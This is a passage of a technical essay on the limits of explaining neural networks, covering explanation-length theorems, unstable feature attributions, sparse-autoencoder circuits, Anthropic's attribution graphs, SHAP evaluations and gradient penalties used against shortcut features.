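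But this calculation shows only that so many boxes are enough, not that they are necessary. A linear model with ten features meets the same conditions if its weights are small, and eleven numbers describe it exactly. Rao adds a lower bound, intended to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but it can't hold for every such model, since a very short program can compute a constant function without error. Even if the bound did hold, the required length would grow only in proportion to d.

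A counting argument gives a lower bound on explanation length that is exponential in the number of features, but only for some models. Suppose the input space is divided into N boxes with sides of length s, and the function has either a bump or a dip of size Gs/2 in each box. There are 2^N such functions, and any two of them differ by Gs at the centre of some box. An explanation with an error below Gs/2 can therefore fit only one of them, so most of them need about N bits. With G = 1, ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, N is 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million. Models this irregular exist, but the argument can't show that a trained network is one of them.

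Rao makes a similar argument about random functions that answer yes or no for every string of n bits. His proof shows that an explanation up to about 18 percent as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but a program that stores 60 percent of the answers and returns "no" for everything else would be wrong on only about 20 percent. Random functions are also the worst case, because they have no pattern for an explanation to use, whereas a network that performs well on new data must have found some pattern.

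Rao is more optimistic about data with a simpler structure. If 1,000 features vary along only ten directions or curves, the exponent in his upper bound falls from 1,000 to ten. This is one reason to look for better features before shortening a list.

### Why a local explanation can be so short

Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold near one input, x₀. He claims that within a distance r of x₀, its length needs to grow only with the logarithm of Gr/τ.

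The proof works when r is at most τ/G. Within that distance the output can't change by more than τ, so the explanation can be the constant f(x₀), which requires writing down only one number. For larger r, the proof divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions but doesn't count the space needed to store a value for each. The claim can't be true in general for larger r, because the bumps and dips from the counting argument also fit inside a larger neighbourhood.

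Rao does establish a short explanation, "the output stays about the same around here". It is accurate, but it doesn't attribute the output to particular features. A gradient takes d numbers instead of one, but its prediction holds over a wider area. If the curvature is at most L, the first-order expansion stays within τ of the model's output up to a distance of √(2τ/L). With G = L = 1 and τ = 0.1, the constant explanation stays within τ up to a distance of 0.1, and the gradient up to about 0.45. So local explanations can be much simpler than global ones, but a local explanation that names the features responsible may still be as long as the input.

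### A trade-off with the difficulty of the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the model's task. They argue that four things can't all be true at once:

- **The environment is complex.** Even given the input, the correct output takes a long program to produce.
- **The AI performs well.** It gives a high probability to the correct output.
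- **People can understand the explanation.** Suzuki and Wang require only that it be short, on the grounds that nobody can read or remember a very long text.
- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants.

Write Q(y|x) for the probability that the AI gives to output y for input x, and C(y|x) for the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on x takes ℓ bits, then

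−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The first term is small when the AI performs well.

The inequality follows from treating the explanation as part of a program. A computer with the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to build a code that gives likely outputs short names. The name for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the name together are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. The logarithm of ℓ covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the name begins.

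As an invented example, suppose the shortest program that turns a caption into a particular picture is 400,000 bits long, and an image generator gives that picture a probability of 2^(−300,000). A completely faithful explanation then needs about 100,000 bits, or 14,000 characters.

Unlike Rao's theorem about a single error, this result connects the explanation to how well the AI works. It also covers long explanations that may be easy to read because they are repetitive, such as Suzuki and Wang's example of "01" repeated a million times. A few words of code can replace such a text, so the inequality would rule out both versions.

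However, the bound is weak for short outputs. A program that contains y can always produce it, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. If a classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, naming the class takes ten bits, so the inequality puts almost no constraint on the explanation. For a chatbot's answer of 500 words, the minimum length it sets for the explanation is never much more than 500 words. The bound is stronger for images and very long texts.

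A task can also be complex just because its output is unpredictable. Suppose the correct output is the result of 1,000 coin flips. The shortest program for a typical result has about 1,000 bits, but the best any AI can do is give each result a probability of 2^(−1,000). The two large terms in the inequality cancel, so it allows a short explanation. "Every result is equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of an AI that performs as well as possible. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the AI predicts something that no short program could predict equally well.

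Nobody knows whether this is true of language or photographs, and Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the complexity of such an environment can't be calculated. They offer the claim as a hypothesis, partly because nobody managed to generate text well before large language models. That is suggestive, but a short program may still exist. They advise designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete, which is a sensible precaution, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it is necessary.

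The full gradient is not completely faithful in this sense, because it doesn't specify the probability of every output even for one input. Saliency maps and short lists of reasons aren't completely faithful either. Suzuki and Wang leave partially faithful explanations for future work, along with models that have a short program but take a very long time to run. The first gap matters most for readers of gradients, who need to know how much faithfulness they must give up and for which changes.

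### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The remaining theorem has nothing to do with length. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by importance when some features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. They prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it reflects the importance of the features in the model.
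- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

This meaning of "completeness" differs from both coverage and the sum rule. A ranking can be complete in this sense and still leave out everything about the model except the order of its features.

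The proof uses the Rashomon property, which means that when two features are collinear, one good model may rely more on the first and another equally good model more on the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must put one feature above the other. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ for the two sensors that always agree are an extreme example. Their gradients are exact, short and easy to read, yet they rank the sensors in opposite orders. A longer explanation would not remove this disagreement.

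According to Caraker and colleagues, there are only two kinds of method. One explains a single model, so it can be faithful and complete, but retraining may flip its ranking of two interchangeable features up to half the time. The other averages attributions over many retrained models and reports ties between interchangeable features. Their method, DASH, does this with SHAP values, and they report that averaging at least 25 models brings the rate of flips below 1 percent.

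They also estimate how much a single model can exaggerate the difference. Gradient boosting builds a model from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. If two correlated features are equally useful, the one that the first tree uses gets most of the credit, because little error is left for the other to correct. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two attributions, where ρ is the correlation between the features. For a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3. The problem also seems to be common, as they found unstable attributions in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

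Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the formula for the gradient boosting ratio also depends on simplifying assumptions about how the trees divide the credit. Lean can confirm that the formula follows from these assumptions, but not that real training satisfies them. Caraker and colleagues add a correction factor to make the formula fit their experiments.

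Whether instability is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, the explanation for a lender's refusal might list income as the main reason after one round of training the model, and the debt-to-income ratio after another. To learn which of the two matters in the world, one model's ranking is poor evidence and a tie is a better answer. But one particular model refused the applicant, and if that model relies on income, a tie based on 24 other models that the lender never used would hide the reason for the decision.

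## Do learned concepts and circuits give shorter lists that stay faithful?

A list of attributions gets shorter if each entry covers more. A researcher can measure how a score responds to stripes instead of to each of 150,528 pixel values. In a language model, an entry might be an internal signal that the subject of a sentence is plural. These lists can be short enough to read. But somebody has to find the new units, usually by training a second model, and that model can be wrong in ways that an input gradient can't.

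### From pixels to sparse features

The simplest larger unit is a region of the picture, as in LIME, but a region shows only where to look.

Named concepts are more informative because their meaning is known from the start. To study stripes, a researcher collects striped and plain pictures and finds the direction in one layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) that best separates them. The researcher then measures how fast the score changes along that direction. However, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that such methods need curated data for each concept, so researchers must already suspect what they will find.

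Looking at single neurons doesn't require such a guess, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many of them.

Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

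h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + e

Each vₖ is a direction, aₖ is how active it is on this input, b is a constant and e is what the sum fails to reproduce. Training penalises both e and the size of the activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. The directions are called sparse features, and people label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Where reconstruction error enters

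Write the model as f(x) = F(h(x)), where F is everything after the chosen layer. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂xᵢ = sum over j of (∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

By the chain rule, the gradient over the input is the product of the gradient over a layer's activations and the derivative of those activations with respect to the input. The first factor alone exactly describes the effects of small interventions on the layer, but it doesn't show which words or pixels produced the activations.

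The derivative with respect to one sparse feature is the slope along its direction, ∇F·vₖ. If the activations change by Δh, the first-order prediction splits into one part per feature plus a remainder:

∇F·Δh = (∇F·v₁)Δa₁ + (∇F·v₂)Δa₂ + … + ∇F·Δe

The split is exact, but only if it includes the last term, which has no label and no meaning to a reader.

Even when the features reconstruct a layer's activations closely, the small error they leave can account for much of the predicted effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3.2, 3.9) and gradient (4, −2). One feature is active, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5, so it contributes (3, 4) and leaves an error of (0.2, −0.1). The feature's derivative is 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, so removing the feature should lower the output by 5 × 0.8 = 4. Removing the error should lower it by 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1. The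 error is 0.2 percent of the squared length of the activations but a fifth of the total predicted effect. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

The dictionary also makes the full list longer. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, and every feature has a derivative whether or not it is active. The short list contains each derivative multiplied by its feature's activation, so inactive features contribute zero. It can therefore suggest what would happen if an active feature were turned off, but not if an inactive one were turned on.

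### Finding a circuit step by step

Marks and colleagues used sparse features to explain how Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The teacher" it should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a number m that measures the behaviour. Here m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is".
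2. Rewrite the activations throughout the model as sparse features and error terms. Each feature or error term at each word position becomes a node in a graph.
3. Score every node by how much m would change if the node took the value it has on the other sentence.
4. Keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold, whatever their sign.
5. Score the connections between nodes in a similar way, and keep the strong ones.
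6. Test the resulting circuit by ablation, which means overwriting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives.

The exact score in step 3 would require a separate run of the model for each node. A first-order expansion gives an estimate for all of them at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ ∂m/∂a × (a_other − a_now)

For example, suppose a "plural subject" feature has an activation of 0 after "The teacher" and 4 after "The teachers", and the derivative of m with respect to that activation is 0.3. Switching the feature on should then raise m by about 1.2. This estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, so it can be inaccurate when the change is large. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two values,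 as integrated gradients do.

### How much of the behaviour does the circuit explain?

For the ablation test, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit C to its average value over the dataset and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit, with every node set to its average. If m is 3 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 1 for the chosen one, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

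Averaged over four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. But the comparison of lengths is biased towards features, because one error node can stand for all of a layer's unexplained activations at one position. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) severely disrupted the model's performance. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that the gap between neurons and features may be smaller than it appears here.

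The circuit they annotated by hand was less faithful. It dealt with sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. The faithfulness of this circuit was 0.21, so by their own measure it misses about four-fifths of the behaviour. The circuit is still intelligible: some features detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the clause that modifies the subject and help move the number to the end of that clause, and others then promote the matching verb form.

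A partial list can still be useful. In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found a circuit of 67 features, read through them, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated language. They removed those 55 and tested the classifier on a balanced set of men and women.

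| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is better evidence of readability than a clarity rating, because people had to use the list to change the model, and the change worked. But the readers were the researchers who built the method, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of features. A subtler bias might be harder to spot.

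An informal replication on GPT-2 small, an older language model, was less encouraging. The replicators applied gradient-based circuit discovery to five prompts and examined the highest-scoring feature for each. Only two of the five features clearly promoted the word or symbol to which the model gave the highest probability, such as the closing bracket after "Copyright (C". Even the strongest features feeding into those two had no clear meaning or seemed unrelated. Five prompts are too few to establish how often the method fails, but they show that a graph of features can look like an explanation without explaining the model's prediction.

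### Anthropic's attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) changes the units again, using transcoders instead of autoencoders. An autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a processing block's output from its input. The paper's transcoders are "cross-layer", meaning that a feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones. This saves readers from following the same concept through a long chain of near-identical features.

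Replacing those blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best replacement for the small model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 percent confident. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining individual answers.

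Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's exact errors on that prompt, and they freeze the attention patterns (which determine how information moves between words) and the scaling factors (which keep activations in range) at their original values. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

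An attribution graph displays this local model. Its nodes are active features, the words of the prompt, error terms and possible outputs. Each connection has the strength

strength = (activation of the source) × (derivative of the target's input with respect to the source)

Everything between two features is now linear, so the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input. The sum rule therefore holds at every feature in the graph, not just at the output.

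The graphs are too big to read whole. Roughly a hundred features are active at each position in the text, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. To choose which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection, rescale the connections into each node to add up to 1, and sum the influence along every path to the output.

Suppose an output, "Austin", gets 75 percent of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 25 percent from "Texas", and "say Austin" in turn gets 60 percent from "Texas" and 40 percent from "capital". The influence of "Texas" is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, and that of "capital" is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Counting only direct connections would miss "capital". Because the method takes absolute values, two strong inputs that cancel both count as important, whereas keeping only the largest net effects can leave them out.

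### What pruning costs

With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and connections by a factor of about 500, while reducing the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Their completeness score, a version of coverage, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that the graph still shows, and counts anything pruned as an error.

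| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes contribute 0.58 to the score, the next 28 add 0.12, and the 181 after that add 0.17. Influence is more concentrated here than in the bell-curve gradient described earlier, where the largest 1 percent of entries carried only 8.4 percent of the variance. The score and the share of variance measure different things, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that changing the units of explanation helps.

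The completeness score gives partial credit, so it can make a graph look better than it is. The stricter replacement score counts only influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt, not at an error node. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers explore them in an interactive viewer and group related features by hand into "supernodes". Three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts might become one box, because all that matters for an acronym is that the word starts with D. The published diagrams show only a few such boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, explaining that they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that merely recognise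 a maths problem. Leaving these out is a sensible way to tell a story, but the completeness scores then apply only to the full pruned graphs and not to the simplified diagrams, which are all that most readers see.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The developers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is their own judgement and they say it is difficult to quantify. They also warn that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

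### Do the graphs predict interventions?

In the best-known example, the prompt calls for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this path by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because if "Texas" were only an artifact of the graph, there would be no reason to expect the swap to produce the capital of California.

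Some successful interventions are less informative. Ameisen and colleagues note that when they suppress a feature, its direct effects on the next features are almost certain to match the graph, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights and frozen attention patterns. The real test is whether the effects further along also match. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, not just to zero, before the output changed much, and they suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

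In broader tests on 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports using the graph to decide which features matter to which others, though the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

The results were worse for predicting exact effects. Disturbing the local replacement model and the original in the same way produced changes one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. So the graph, like the input gradient, becomes less reliable after larger changes.

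Some failures come from parts of the model that the graph doesn't represent. After a story about visiting Aunt Sally, a model given "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it, because the attention patterns are frozen. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

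Inactive features can matter too. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names switch off. Explaining why a model gives a confident wrong answer may require knowing why those features were inactive, but a list of active features leaves them out.

A dictionary with more features usually leaves a smaller error, but its features tend to be more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single "say during" feature that was active on all twelve. People can group the specific features by hand, but this takes work and probably loses information.

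Labels are another source of error. For addition problems, the researchers could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. They had labeled one feature as detecting any sum that ends in 5, but it detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A faithful graph with a wrong label still misleads its reader, and labels are much harder to check for most topics than for addition.

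### Attributions over sparse features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether standard attribution methods identify the sparse features that matter. They trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, using activations from a 32,768-feature autoencoder for the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. They then used SHAP and other methods to score the features by their contribution to the classifiers' output.

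Xie and Al-Moubayed tested which features affected GPT-2 itself by increasing each one and measuring the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They tested 116 features that were active in at least 5 percent of reviews and had a nonzero weight in a linear classifier. Importance means the size of the effect, and direction also includes its sign.

| Classifier | Scoring method | Correlation for importance | Correlation for direction |
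|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP was slightly informative about which features had large effects, but not about whether they made the model more positive or more negative. On the neural network, the attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other and agreed much less with the interventions, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

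The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and a background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 reviews, using 100 reviews from the same dataset as the background. A feature's average activation should be nearly equal in the two sets, so the sign of the difference is largely chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.50 in the test reviews and 0.52 in the background, its averaged SHAP value is −0.04, even though increasing the feature's activation always makes the classifier more positive. The weights don't depend on this difference, which may be why they did much better on direction.

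SHAP values for individual reviews helped a little. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features that were active in a review, the average correlation for direction was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network.

The attributions and the interventions also concern different models, since SHAP explains the added classifier while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words. A feature can help a classifier recognise a good review even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose "wonderful", so explaining a classifier trained on a model's features is not the same as explaining the model. In the linear case the SHAP values are exact for the classifier, so the poor match can't come from unfaithfulness to it. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch on purpose because people usually want to learn about the language model.

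In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. A score of 0.5 means a method found the affected features no better than chance, and 1 means it found them perfectly. SHAP scored 0.792 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, a short list is badly suited to explaining the effect of deleting a word.

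### Turning a circuit into a sentence

A sentence is easier to read than a graph, but someone still has to check that it describes the circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, tried to automate turning circuits into sentences for a well-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Mahale used interventions to find the six most important of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Together, these six accounted for 61.4 percent of the difference in score between the two names. A language model then used the measurements to write explanations, for example that GPT-2 chose "Mary" because one head put 66.5 percent of its attention on "Mary" and 7.0 percent on "John".

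Mahale scored the explanations in two ways. Sufficiency measures whether the heads a sentence mentions account for the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much of the score difference disappears when those heads are removed. The F1 score combines both.

| Heads mentioned | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from the circuit | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
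| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Removing the six circuit heads left 78 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" intact. Mahale attributes this to backup heads that do the same job, which is plausible, but removing six random heads reduced the preference slightly more. The circuit's combined score also barely differs from that of a random choice of heads. The 100 percent sufficiency figure is hard to reconcile with the 61.4 percent from the first measurement, so it probably doesn't show that the circuit fully accounts for the prediction.

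The sentences also give the amount of attention as the reason for the answer, but the heads chosen by attention did worst on sufficiency, so attention is a poor measure of what caused the answer. Mahale's quality score doesn't detect this problem because it is based on whether a sentence mentions the heads, percentages and names. The language model's sentences scored 99 percent, compared with 60 percent for a fixed template. No people took part in the evaluation, so we don't know whether the sentences would help anyone predict GPT-2's output.

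### Counting the features and the error together

A fair comparison should charge an explanation both for its length and for what it leaves out. Description length does this by counting everything in bits, and Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a way to score sparse autoencoders. The total for one set of activations is

total bits = (which features are active) + (how active they are) + (the remaining error)

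Suppose we want to recover 99 percent of the variance in a layer with 512 activations, using a dictionary of 32,768 features. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the activations and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that each feature's activation takes 8 bits.

| Method | Variance the features leave out | Bits for the features | Bits for the error | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
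| No features | 100% | 0 | 1,701 | 1,701 |
| 20 active features | 10% | 399 | 850 | 1,249 |
| 50 active features | 10% | 936 | 850 | 1,786 |
| 50 active features | 1% | 936 | 0 | 936 |

With 50 features that leave out 10 percent of the variance, the full description is longer than it would be without any features. A researcher who counted only active features would see 50 entries instead of 512 and conclude that the list was much shorter. A bigger dictionary also lengthens the description, because it takes more bits to specify which features are active. Splitting "say during" into dozens of narrow features therefore helps only if it reduces the error or the number of active features enough to offset those extra bits.

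These totals leave out the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, storing 32,768 directions of 512 numbers each takes about 134 million bits. A computer stores the dictionary once and can reuse it for every input, but a reader has to learn what each new feature means.

Description length also gives every bit equal weight, although a reader learns something from a bit that identifies a "plural subject" feature and nothing from a bit of error. Variance may also be the wrong measure of what is missing, because an error with 0.2 percent of the variance can have a fifth of the effect, as in the two-neuron example. It would be better to score an explanation of behaviour by counting the bits needed to correct its predictions of the output.

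### Is there a short account to find?

An essay on mechanistic interpretability in the magazine *AI Frontiers* raises the more basic objection that a complex system may have no short mechanistic account. If a network's abilities come from a vast number of small, interacting parts, better features will make the account more accurate but not short. The theorems on explanation length don't settle whether this is true of trained networks, but the experience of Lindsey and colleagues gives it some support. They write that the model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

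One reply is that an account need not mention every part. An engineer can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules. Causal abstraction is a way to say when such a summary is legitimate. It requires a translation from the network's many internal values to a few larger variables, and a simple model of how those variables affect each other. The summary is faithful if two procedures always agree:

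- Change the network's internal values, let it run, and translate the result.
- Translate the change first, make it in the simple model, and run that instead.

For the Dallas prompt, the larger variables might be the city, the state and the capital. Changing the state to California in the simple model produces Sacramento, and making the corresponding change to the features inside Claude produced the same answer. Three variables can therefore be enough to predict the result of intervening on many activations. Supernodes are an informal version of the same idea.

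But the summary also has to predict the effects of other interventions. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so a simple chain from city to state to capital leaves out part of the mechanism.

Two variables, the final digit and the approximate size of the answer, also describe broadly how the model adds, but they don't predict every answer. When the model adds 36 and 59, separate groups of features handle the two variables. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

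The translation's complexity also needs a limit. Without one, the translation can do the calculation itself and make almost any simple model appear to fit. And if nobody can understand the translation, the explanation as a whole is still hard to understand, however short the summary is.

Causal abstraction is most convincing as a reply when someone asks about one behaviour. A network could have a million behaviours, each with a three-variable account, and still have no short account as a whole. The separate accounts would be enough for someone who wants to know how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but not for an auditor who has to rule out a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

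## What can be done with a gradient that nobody reads in full?

An exact list can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. A training program can act on every entry, and someone with a specific question may need only two or three. But a person still has to decide what the program should do or which entries to look up, and a poor choice can make even an exact list useless.

### Putting the gradient into training

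Ross and colleagues used gradients mainly to correct models that rely on the wrong features. For each training example, someone marks the features that should be irrelevant. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of gᵢ² over the marked features) + λ₂ × (sum of squared network weights)

where the sums cover all training examples, and gᵢ is the derivative, with respect to feature i, of the log probabilities added up over all classes. The middle term makes it costly for the network to respond to a marked feature, and λ₁ sets how costly. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

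They shrank the gradient entries for irrelevant features instead of enlarging those for relevant ones, because even a relevant feature can have a small gradient far from the decision boundary. They also left the irrelevant features in the data, in case some had been marked irrelevant by mistake.

This training needs new explanations for the examples at every step, so speed matters. In one test on a laptop, a gradient took about half a millisecond and a LIME explanation took 2.6 seconds.

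Ross and colleagues' clearest experiment used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4 × 4 grey swatch in one corner of each picture. The swatch's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures, where every 7 had a swatch of shade 80, but was random in the test pictures. The network reached 99.6 percent accuracy in training but only 55 percent on the test. The same network trained on ordinary digits reached 98 percent in training and 96 percent on the test. When they marked the swatches as irrelevant, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose to match the result for ordinary digits. Nobody had to read the roughly 47 million gradient entries for MNIST's standard training set, which has 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels each.

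The result is better evidence than a small penalty term would have been, because the penalty limits only the slope at the training pictures. The saturated network described earlier shows that a feature with zero slope can still matter when the change is large. The random swatches were large changes, and the network still performed well.

The formula understates a feature's influence near the decision boundary. If two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the log-odds. At p = ½ this is zero, however strongly the feature affects the prediction. Networks rarely assign probabilities near ½ to their training examples, so this may matter little in practice. Ross and colleagues found that summing the log-probabilities of all classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

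### Who marks the irrelevant features?

The swatches were easy to mark because Ross and colleagues had put them there. In another test, a network could classify pictures of 5 × 5 pixels by either of two rules. The researchers switched it from one rule to the other by marking about 1,000 examples, or 5 percent of the data. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them. Marking need not take long, but someone has to know what to mark, which Ross and colleagues concede is difficult for features without a clear meaning.

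Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on data held back from training, but if those data contain the same swatches, a network that relies on the swatches will still score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend matching the sizes of the two terms.

A penalty can also suppress the wrong features. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses penalties in a simplified linear setting, where the gradient is the model's weights. If a shortcut is correlated with unlabelled causes of the outcome, the penalty can't separate the two, and it may also weaken features that cause the outcome. L1, a common penalty, favours models with few features, so it may even keep a shortcut that is a proxy for several unlabelled causes.

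Ross and colleagues also describe a version that needs no marks from an expert. It trains an ordinary network, marks the largest entries of its gradients, trains another network to avoid them, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, one repeat recovered the accuracy for ordinary digits, but by the last repeat the network was using the swatches again in some cases. The method produces several models that work for different reasons, and an expert has to choose among them. For that, the expert still needs either a readable explanation or test data without the shortcut.

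### Looking up a few entries

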